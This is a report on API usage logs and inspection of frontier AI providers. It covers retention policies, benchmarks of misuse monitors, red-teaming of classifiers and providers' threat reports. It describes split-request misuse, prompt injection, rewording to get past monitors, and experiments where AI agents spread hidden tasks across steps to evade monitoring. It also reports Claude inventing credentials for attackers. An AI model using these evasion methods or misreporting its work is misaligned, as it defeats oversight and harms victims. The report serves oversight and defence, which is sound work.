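# API Usage Logging and Inspections of Frontier AI on the Nuclear Model

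## What API logs record and what inspectors check

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that develop the leading ones mostly run them on their own computers, or on those of a cloud company, and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request and gets an answer back. Every request passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can store it in an API log, together with the answer and the account that sent it. Developers keep these logs mainly to catch misuse, such as data extortion or attempts to get help with dangerous biology.

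Some people want outsiders to be able to inspect those records and the companies that keep them. They usually model this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from civil plants to weapons. An API log is an obvious thing for an AI inspector to request, but its usefulness depends on what it contains, who holds it and what the inspector is trying to find out.

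### The path of one request

A company might sell a chemistry tutoring app built on another company's model. When a student types a question, the app's server adds its own instructions and sends the combined text (the prompt) to the model provider, along with a key that identifies the tutoring company's account. The provider runs the model and returns its output, which the app shows to the student. A misuse monitor, an automated system that reads model traffic and flags activity that looks harmful, may also score the exchange. The tutoring company can record who the student is, what they asked and what came back. The provider has no direct contact with the student but can record the account, the prompt and the output.

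Many customers go through a cloud reseller instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock. AWS copies the model developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers cannot enter those accounts, so they have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. If the tutoring company buys its model this way, AWS may have a record of the student's question, but the model's developer does not.

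The division of records between reseller and developer can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Bedrock customers could use Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS's *Data retention* now lists that setting as a legacy mode in which AWS keeps the data, shares none of it, and does any human review itself. An inspector looking for Fable 5 traffic from Bedrock would have to go to AWS.

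### What a log holds, and for how long

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists the fields in a log entry. Each entry gives the time of the request, the account number, the region, a unique request number, the name of the model and the identity of the software role that made the call. It also contains the prompt, the output and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in each. Bedrock fills in every field automatically except optional labels that the caller can add. This log belongs to the customer and is kept in the customer's own storage. Logging is off until the customer turns it on.

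A provider's own log has much the same content and metadata, plus the scores its classifiers gave the traffic. An inspector can judge from the prompts and outputs what a user was trying to do. The metadata shows only how much an account used a model, and when. The scores perhaps reveal the most about the provider itself, since they show what its monitors had detected by a given date.

OpenAI generates what it calls abuse monitoring logs for API use by default and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can apply for exceptions. The main one is zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. By late 2026 OpenAI's documentation described six arrangements:

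| Arrangement | Prompts and outputs in monitoring logs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Kept for up to 30 days | Applies unless OpenAI has approved another arrangement |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Left out, with rare exceptions for images and files | Features that store data in order to work can still do so |
| Zero Data Retention | Left out, with the same exceptions | Also turns off optional storage of responses |
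| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Left out; automated monitoring continues | The customer must provide storage that it controls |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Kept, encrypted, on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | No human review unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | OpenAI staff may read the flagged content |

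OpenAI can, with notice, impose the last two arrangements on customers who already have one of the exceptions by making particular models ineligible for that exception.

OpenAI still keeps some data under zero data retention (ZDR). It scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even for ZDR customers. Some features, including stored conversations and fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data), are not eligible for ZDR and may store content even when a customer has it. ZDR also applies only to customer content. OpenAI separately collects "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information, and it lists classifier scores as metadata derived from content rather than as content. Under that wording, OpenAI could keep a score without keeping the text that produced it. An inspector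 examining a ZDR customer would then see that the account existed, how heavily it used the models, and possibly that a classifier had flagged something, but could not read the flagged text.

The older form of ZDR also makes some misuse harder to detect. Safety systems judge each interaction individually, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges. Some serious risks show up only across several interactions, which a monitor cannot compare if they are not retained. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Split-request misuse, in which someone pursues a harmful goal through several requests that each look harmless, is hard to detect for the same reason.

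Anthropic gave this as its reason for ending ZDR as a standard option on its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required at least 30 days' retention for those models on every platform that sells them. Customers disputed the rule, and Anthropic now offers eligible customers a temporary exception, according to its *Covered Models*. Its other models keep their earlier terms. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of October 2026, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but only flagged traffic to most OpenAI models. For older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, it keeps nothing for review. Whether a record of a given request exists depends on the model, the route and the customer's contract.

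### Customers and their users

The provider in the tutoring example has a contract with the tutoring company, which pays the bills and holds the API key, but not with the students. If one of ten thousand students asks how to make a nerve agent, the provider sees a worrying prompt from an account otherwise used to help teenagers with homework.

OpenAI's remedy is the "safety identifier", a label that the customer attaches to each request and keeps the same for each user. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. It advises customers to use a hash of the username or email address, which is a string computed from the name or address that does not reveal it. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI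 ends the whole organisation's access to the model. If the customer has sent identifiers, OpenAI can instead block only the user responsible.

This depends a good deal on the customer. A blocked student can return under a new name unless the tutoring company prevents it. OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many providers, sends the provider a hashed identity. If OpenRouter's customer supplies no user label, all of that customer's users look like a single account to the provider.

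An inspector will therefore often be able to trace activity in a provider's log only to a company. Only the tutoring company can match a hash to a student. OpenAI also makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so it relies most on customers' supervision when it keeps the least data. Any inspection scheme that aimed to find individual wrongdoers would have to reach beyond the handful of large AI companies to their many customers.

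### The parts of verification

Arms control has fairly settled terms for checking on other parties. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts, describes verification as collecting and analyzing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. To see how the several parts of verification fit together in practice, suppose a law requires providers of frontier models to keep API logs for 30 days and to cut off customers who repeatedly seek help with making pathogens.

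The law needs a rule that someone can check. The UN panel recommended defining obligations so that they can be verified effectively, and it listed the precision of the wording among the factors that determine whether inspectors can detect a breach. The word "repeatedly" would be too imprecise, though a number might work.

A *declaration* comes next, in which the inspected party states what it has and does. The provider might report how many requests it served, how many its monitors flagged and how many accounts it closed. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that several jurisdictions already require AI developers to report on themselves, and that this does not replace external oversight.

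Inspectors can compare a declaration with a *measurement*. IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material. For AI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors measure the chips' work, for instance with power meters or devices that intercept data passing between chips, and check whether the declared activity adds up to the total. They expect such devices to remain vulnerable to circumvention until substantial further research is done.

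In an *inspection*, people visit the site and can sample records and question staff. The UN panel observed that inspectors must reach a site before the signs of a violation disappear, and this applies to API logs too. If a provider deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days, an inspector who arrives in the sixth week after a violation will find only those records of it that the provider had some reason to keep.

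Last, breaches need a response. The UN panel held that verification deters breaches only if clear and assured consequences follow, and it separated inadvertent breaches, which may call for advice and help, from deliberate ones. By that distinction, a provider whose logging accidentally failed for a weekend would be treated differently from one that switched it off for a favoured customer. In arms control, international bodies may gather the facts, but the states party to an agreement make the final judgement on compliance. Baker and colleagues point out that if a party refuses to cooperate, others can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

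Baker and colleagues also separate two tasks for an inspector, establishing that the declared activity is what the party claims it is and establishing that there is no undeclared activity. The same distinction applies to API logs. An inspector can test the entries in a log one by one, for example by asking the customer whether it sent the request, but these tests can't show whether the log is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing relevant. A log can have gaps without any intent to deceive. The customer log that AWS offers on Bedrock does not capture calls that arrive through one of the service's two main entry points, and an auditor would learn this from the manual, not from the log.

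### Who checks whom, and what

The nuclear comparison tends to conflate two relationships. In one, the customer is under suspicion, and the provider writes the usage policy, monitors use and decides which accounts to close. In the other, the provider is under suspicion, and an outside inspector checks it, using the provider's own logs as evidence. The word "safeguards" adds to the confusion because AI companies use it for their misuse controls, while the IAEA uses it for its system of declarations, measurements and inspections. "Nuclear safeguards" is a clearer term for the IAEA's system.

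A nuclear plant's accounts describe the plant's own material, but an API log describes what users did, so an inspector learns less about the provider from it. A careful provider with sensitive monitors may log thousands of flagged requests, while a provider whose monitors do not work may log none. To judge the provider, an inspector would need to know what its staff did after a flag and how soon they did it. Some records of staff actions exist. Anthropic states that a tamper-proof log records each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, and that reviewers cannot suppress the entry. An inspector would probably learn more about Anthropic's conduct from that log than from the conversations.

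Inspectors could also examine other stages of a model's life, such as training, when the model is made. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips, often for months. API logs are of little use at this stage because customers cannot yet send requests to the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) instead proposes locating and counting the chips, installing cameras to ensure they stay in place, and checking that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

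*Deployment* means putting a model into service, and the rules on it concern whether the developer tested the model and what protections it added. According to Scher and Thiergart, one of the main difficulties is making sure that the model being evaluated is the same as the one in service. The model name in the log entry helps a little, but the provider's or reseller's own system fills it in, so it does not establish which model actually ran.

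*Use* is what people then do with the model, and API logs mainly apply here. Scher and Thiergart consider use difficult to monitor because the monitor has to know about every running copy of the model. Some copies run in the data centres of resellers, which each have their own retention rules. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, can run on anyone's hardware without the developer seeing anything. For closed models, Scher and Thiergart think it is promising to combine strong security, which stops the parameters from leaving a data centre, with close monitoring of that data centre. A thief who obtained the parameters could run the model on private machines without leaving any trace in the provider's API log.

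## Controlled tests of misuse monitors

Researchers test misuse monitors on conversations whose purpose they already know, so they can count both what a monitor flags and what misuse it misses. A provider can count only the flags in its real API logs, because those conversations aren't labeled by purpose. However, an AI model usually writes the test conversations.

### Harm that no single request shows

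A monitor that scores each request separately can catch someone who asks directly for something dangerous, but it tends to miss misuse split across several requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) explain in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that in such cases the probability of a harmful goal is close to zero given one message alone, but approaches one given that message and everything before it. Judging single messages better would not help, because the evidence is in the combination of messages.

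In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy, a "sequential monitor" that rereads the user's requests after each new one and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. The monitor halts the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. Pramod and colleagues report that in this work, which covered ten models, a small model with a carefully designed prompt beat reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) at a fraction of the cost. The scoring was lenient in one respect, since flagging the user's first request earned full credit, however little evidence that request contained.

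The advantage of reading earlier messages seems robust. Pramod and colleagues ran both kinds of monitor on nine models, and the one that read the whole conversation separated harmful from harmless conversations better on all nine. However, their harmful requests came from Chen's dataset, so this is not a fully independent check.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or web search. In 1,165 of the transcripts, a user leads the agent through a task in small steps, and 582 of those tasks are harmful. Another 582 harmful transcripts also contain unrelated harmless requests. In 2,828 more, a third party has planted an instruction in an email or other tool result that the agent reads, which researchers call prompt injection, and the agent either obeys or ignores it. The remaining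 1,644 follow a harmful conversation until the agent refuses to continue.

Earlier benchmarks mostly measured whether a monitor flagged a harmful conversation at all. Pramod and colleagues also measured when it did so. In one 72-message transcript, a user directs an agent to steal passwords from a company's staff. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It commits to passing on the stolen data at message 67 and does so at message 68. The *harm window* runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the point where it carries out the overall goal, which here means messages 25 to 68. The draft at message 14 falls outside the window because it counts as preparation.

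The *interval metric* gives a monitor one point if the first message it flags, t, falls within the window that opens at message E and closes at message X (E ≤ t ≤ X), and zero otherwise. *Recall*, the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags anywhere, is the sum of the shares it first flags before, during and after the window. The median window was ten messages long for split requests and two for injected instructions.

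Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general-purpose language models with various prompts, and three used guard models, classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The configurations differed in how much of the transcript they read, how often they gave a score, and whether they judged the content of the conversation or the agent's latest action. Each monitor gave scores from 1 to 10 and raised a flag when a score reached a chosen threshold. The researchers allowed only thresholds at which the monitor flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

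### High detection and poor timing

The table shows results for five of the prompted monitors, all running on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Recall and the share in the window are each monitor's best results within the 10% limit.

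| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUC | Recall | In window | Injected instructions: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message; the action in it | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | – |
| Whole conversation; agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | Over 99% | 95% |
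| Quotes picked from the conversation; how suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | Over 99% | 90% |
| User requests and tool results only; chance of a harmful goal (a prompt from Chen and colleagues) | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 0.51 | No usable threshold | – |

On split requests, the monitor that judged overall intent has the highest AUC in the table but nearly the worst timing. This is possible because AUC is calculated from the highest score in each transcript, regardless of where it occurred. That monitor flagged 96% of the harmful transcripts, but its first flag fell inside the harm window in only 17%. Most of the other first flags came too early. In a follow-up analysis, late flags made up at most 3% for any monitor.

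Many of the early flags were reasonable. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as searching for a target's login details, two fell on steps that were already harmful but mislabelled, and one had no basis. The monitor of overall intent scored the user's messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged a request immediately before the agent agreed to it, which counted as one message too early. Counting only its scores on agent messages raised its share in the window from 17% to 41%.

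The results also look better than they should because the researchers picked the best threshold for each measure using the same transcripts on which they reported it. When they fixed thresholds beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the share in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. For the monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the latest action, the share fell from 43% to 21%.

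How much this matters depends on who uses the flag. A provider that blocks users automatically would often cut off someone who had not yet done anything harmful. Timing matters less to an inspector who reads the log three weeks later, because an early flag still leads to the right conversation. Recall matters more for that purpose, and it is high. But timing does matter if the inspector is judging the provider. If a rule required providers to act on evidence of harm, someone would have to decide whether the draft at message 14 was enough evidence, and that question would come up constantly with monitors that mostly flag preparation.

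Refusals complicate the counting further. Each of the benchmark's 1,644 refusal transcripts copies a harmful conversation up to a certain message and then has the agent decline. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor of overall intent still flagged between 82% and 99% of the conversations on nine of the ten models that ran it. On most models it scored the refusal 8 or more out of 10, apparently because a refusal to help with fraud confirms that fraud was the aim. Monitors that judged the agent's action did better but still flagged 28–48% on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never did the harmful thing. They also accept that the request is grounds for suspicion, and an inspector concerned with users rather than agents might want to see such cases. A provider's declared number of flags would mean little unless the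 provider separated refused attempts from completed ones.

Scanning a large log for split requests does not necessarily require a frontier model. Both whole-conversation monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even on a model with two billion parameters. Rereading the conversation at every step is a bigger computational burden, because the text to process grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Asking the monitor to reason at length before scoring multiplied its output by between 38 and 113 on Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, and slightly lowered AUC.

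### Instructions planted by a third party

Monitors that judged content did little better than chance on injected instructions, with an AUC of 0.52 for the monitor of overall intent. In this part of the benchmark, harmful and harmless transcripts both contain a planted instruction and differ only in whether the agent follows it, so a monitor that looks for alarming content finds it in both. The monitor of overall intent gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate under 10%. Asking the same model to rate the agent's latest action in the same conversation, rather than overall intent, raised the AUC to 0.99.

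The guard models also did worse on injected instructions. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on split requests and 0.80 on injected instructions, while Qwen3Guard fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Their lists of unsafe content have no category for an agent that obeys someone other than its user. Replacing Llama Guard's list with the benchmark's own policy made no difference on injected instructions. Model size made a large difference for the monitor that judged the latest action, whose share of first flags in the window rose from 26% on a two-billion-parameter model to 94% on a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family.

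An inspector therefore needs the agent's outputs and tool calls as well as the prompts, since the prompts alone may not show whether the agent followed a planted instruction. Finding out who planted the instruction requires more information. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that applications record the source, author and date of every document they retrieve. If the customer's software retrieves the documents, the customer would hold that record, and the model provider might see only the retrieved text.

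### Misuse spread over many sessions

Every transcript in the Oxford benchmark is a single conversation. A user can spread misuse across many conversations, and a monitor that reads each one separately then has the same problem as one that reads single requests. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three ways of reading a series of sessions. The test had 26 attack scenarios, each spread over roughly 20 to 40 sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios. An AI model then rewrote individual attack sessions to look harmless, while keeping the concrete traces of what the attacker was doing.

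| How the monitor reads the sessions | Attacks caught, original version | Attacks caught, rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| The whole log at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Up to 50 fragments selected as the most suspicious | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

The original version barely tested cross-session detection, since a monitor that read one session at a time caught every attack. In the rewritten version, this monitor missed 12 attacks. A monitor that read the whole log caught five of those 12 but missed six that the single-session monitor caught. The largest log used under 15% of the text the model could take in at once. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious sessions had little effect on the verdict when dozens of ordinary ones surrounded them.

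The selective monitor held up best, although it flagged three of the 14 harmless scenarios that Azarafrooz designed to look suspicious. These results should carry limited weight. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, proposes the selective approach himself, and has not released its code. All the monitors ran on Claude models, and he warns that with so few scenarios, the statistical uncertainty is larger than most of the differences between monitors. The general pattern is plausible nonetheless, and it suggests that a provider that retains every session still needs a good way to pick out the few that matter.

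The test was also easier than real monitoring because each monitor received a ready-made set of related sessions. A provider or inspector would have to find those sessions among millions, perhaps under several accounts. In 2026, Stein and colleagues addressed a related problem with Meerkat, which searches many agent transcripts at once. They argue that judging transcripts separately misses failures visible only in aggregate. Tests would be more informative for inspection if the monitor first had to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Neither Azarafrooz's benchmark nor the Oxford one attempts this at scale.

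### Classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic has tested its "constitutional classifiers" on real customers' traffic. These are monitors trained on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version. The first stage screens every exchange while the model is still writing its answer, using a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. If the result looks suspicious, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

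Anthropic ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The screening stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation in a previous study. The new system used about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that read every exchange in full.

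The 0.05% figure puts an upper limit on the system's false-positive rate. Even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about one harmless query in 2,000, far below the 10% limit in the Oxford benchmark. The two figures are not quite comparable, though, because Anthropic counted single queries, and a long conversation gives a monitor many chances to make a mistake. Anthropic's classifiers also look for one narrow class of danger, while the Oxford monitors had to recognise everything from fraud to harassment. The 0.05% figure does not directly show how much misuse the system caught, because nobody knew how many of the queries were harmful.

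To find out what got through, Anthropic paid people to try to defeat the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to obtain detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one serious weakness, defined as an approach that answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an approach that answered all eight to that standard. The older systems had done worse:

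| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading prompt and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production system with internal screening | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Some rows record only one or two weaknesses, so the differences between the last three systems could easily be chance. The improvement over the oldest system is more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues attribute it to reading prompt and output together, since an output can look innocent without the question it answers. An inspector's log would need to keep the two together for the same reason. If the inspector wanted to check the screening stage, the log would also need to include the classifier scores. These depend on the model's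 internal activity, which a text log does not record, so the inspector would otherwise need access to the model to recompute them.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful and that a monitor catches 90 of them. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how much misuse providers face. The monitor's false-positive rate then determines what share of its flags are correct.

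| False-positive rate | Harmless sessions flagged | All sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 100,080 | 0.09% |
| 2% | 19,998 | 20,088 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | about 590 | 15% |

At a 10% false-positive rate, reviewers would read more than 1,100 flagged sessions for each harmful one. If each session took five minutes to review, which is also an assumption, reviewing all of them would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. At a 0.1% rate, it would take about 90 hours. That workload is manageable, but 11 out of 12 flagged sessions would still belong to people who did nothing wrong, and reviewers would have to read their conversations to establish that.

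The table holds the number caught at 90, which is a generous assumption because a stricter threshold normally misses more. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% as a common limit on false positives at which most of their monitors had a usable threshold. When they ran their three main monitors on Gemma against both kinds of threat, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold at a 2% limit. The monitors gave too many harmless transcripts the maximum score, and no threshold can separate those from harmful ones with the same score. Results for Claude Haiku 4.5, on a quarter-sized sample of split requests, show the same trade-off. With a threshold of 9 out of 10, its two whole-conversation monitors wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts. Raising the threshold to 10 removed every false positive but left recall at only 55%.

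There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. First, the benchmark's harmless transcripts are counterparts of its harmful ones, so the same monitors would probably flag a smaller share of everyday traffic, much of which looks nothing like an attack. Second, monitors can work in stages, as Anthropic's do. If a monitor that uses little compute wrongly flags 10% of harmless sessions and a better one then wrongly upholds 1% of those flags, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%. This works only if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first, and the second will also dismiss some real misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their internal screening and their separate classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, which partly explains why the combination performed well.

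A flag gives an inspector a reason to look at a conversation, but by itself it is weak evidence of misuse. To compare two providers' flags, the inspector would also need each provider's false-positive rate. These rates are hard to measure on real traffic because someone has to read a sample of flagged conversations to find which flags were wrong.

### Adversaries who adapt

Simulated traffic poorly represents the people an inspector most wants to catch, because they will try to evade detection. Pramod and colleagues ran a small test of such evasion using transcripts that a monitor had already flagged. An AI model had up to five tries to reword each transcript so that it was no longer flagged but was still harmful. It succeeded on at most 5 of 40 transcripts in any run. However, the rewording could not change what the agent had done, and a real adversary can choose different actions from the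 start.

Monitors do much worse in tests that allow this. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 collection of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a false-positive rate of 1%, missed 20 of them in all ten trials. In another 2026 experiment, by Hills and colleagues, an agent that spread a hidden task over several pieces of work evaded monitors at least 65% of the time. In both cases the adversary was the AI agent itself, which had full information about what it was doing at each step. A human who has to coax a model into helping has less control, so human misuse may be easier to detect than these figures suggest. Pramod and colleagues say they cannot determine from their fixed transcripts where between the two results a live human adversary would fall.

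Anthropic's paid testers were closer to real attackers, since they could see how a live system responded and adapt. But they worked on set questions under bounty programme rules. Experts outside the programme defeated the two-classifier system that preceded the production version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A state or a well-funded criminal group might have similar resources and far more time.

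In the Oxford benchmark, a single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent's messages and made up the result of every tool call. It was given the user's goal when it wrote the split-request transcripts, so it may have left clues that real traffic would lack. The researchers tested for some of these clues and found no sign that the monitor relied on them, but they could not rule out others. The labels are also uncertain. AI models labelled the message where the harm began in each split-request conversation, and two of them chose the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts they both labelled.

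A simulation also fixes in advance which records the monitor receives. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that two models together can produce harmful results that neither produces alone, so one provider's log may contain only part of the activity. Simulations cannot establish how often people attempt serious misuse, the number that the base-rate calculation depends on most. Providers' reports of campaigns they have caught give some indication, but they leave out the campaigns they missed.

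## What providers report finding in their logs

Several AI companies publish threat reports describing people they caught misusing their models and how the companies responded. These reports are the best public evidence of what providers can find in their logs, because they cover real traffic, including some from people trying hard to avoid detection. However, the companies choose which cases to publish, and the reports often mix API use with consumer chat.

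### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

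This was split-request misuse on a large scale. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate one at a time, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. At its peak the campaign ran several operations a second, far faster than a person could type. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran undetected, but it was long enough for some of the intrusions to succeed.

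Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. An outside inspector would face the same volume of data with less knowledge of the company's systems.

The log was also an unreliable record of what had happened. Claude frequently overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An inspector who believed the outputs could have counted break-ins that never occurred. Users also exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian operation whose staff used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their own achievements. They asked the model to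 find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. An investigator needs evidence from victims or other platforms to check such claims.

### Copying through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. Providers object when a competitor covertly trains on their models' outputs.

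In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 per account, which would not stand out for a business customer. Individual prompts also looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Monitoring one account at a time would probably miss this pattern.

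By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed seven Chinese companies. Anthropic gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period counted (2026) | Exchanges attributed | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
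| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two companies obtained exchanges less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their own users' conversations. MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect the traffic.

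In February, Anthropic had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. The later figures are far higher. Better detection may account for part of the increase, so the figures do not show how fast the copying grew. But the first round of bans and publicity did not stop it.

Outsiders can check little of this. TechInformed found in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly. OpenAI has made similar accusations. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. Johnson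 (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

Two competing providers have named the same companies, which makes the accusations more credible. But the accusations are not fully independent, because the providers exchange technical indicators and both would benefit if governments acted against their Chinese rivals.

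### How investigators link accounts

To find these campaigns, Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together, a step the controlled tests mostly left out. It compared the network addresses, metadata and infrastructure behind the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical, synchronised patterns. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Other providers sometimes confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

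Most of this evidence is outside the text of the prompts, so an inspector could link many accounts without reading a conversation. These might include accounts with zero data retention (ZDR), since a provider may still keep their usage and billing data. But providers usually store payment and sign-up details in other databases, so a scheme that gave inspectors access only to the API logs would leave out some of the most useful records.

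Linking accounts also catches some that did nothing harmful. In one of the September cases, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the actor. This seems reasonable if all nine belonged to the same team. But colleagues in one office can share a network address, and so can strangers who buy from the same reseller. Anthropic doesn't report how often it links the wrong people.

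### What exposed the other campaigns

The September report covers many kinds of misuse besides copying. The following cases show how differently they came to light.

| What Anthropic found | What exposed it | How long it ran | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | Not stated | Account removed; new automated detection |
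| Guidance software for rockets and missiles, developed in Yemen | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work | Not stated | Accounts banned; information shared with partners |
| Software for an attack-drone swarm, developed in Russia | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work | From mid-May 2026 | Accounts banned |
| Hacking of European political parties, media and think tanks | Not stated | About a month | Campaign disrupted |
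| A network of over 20 deceptive dating apps | Not stated | At least two weeks in April 2026 | Accounts banned; other AI companies told |

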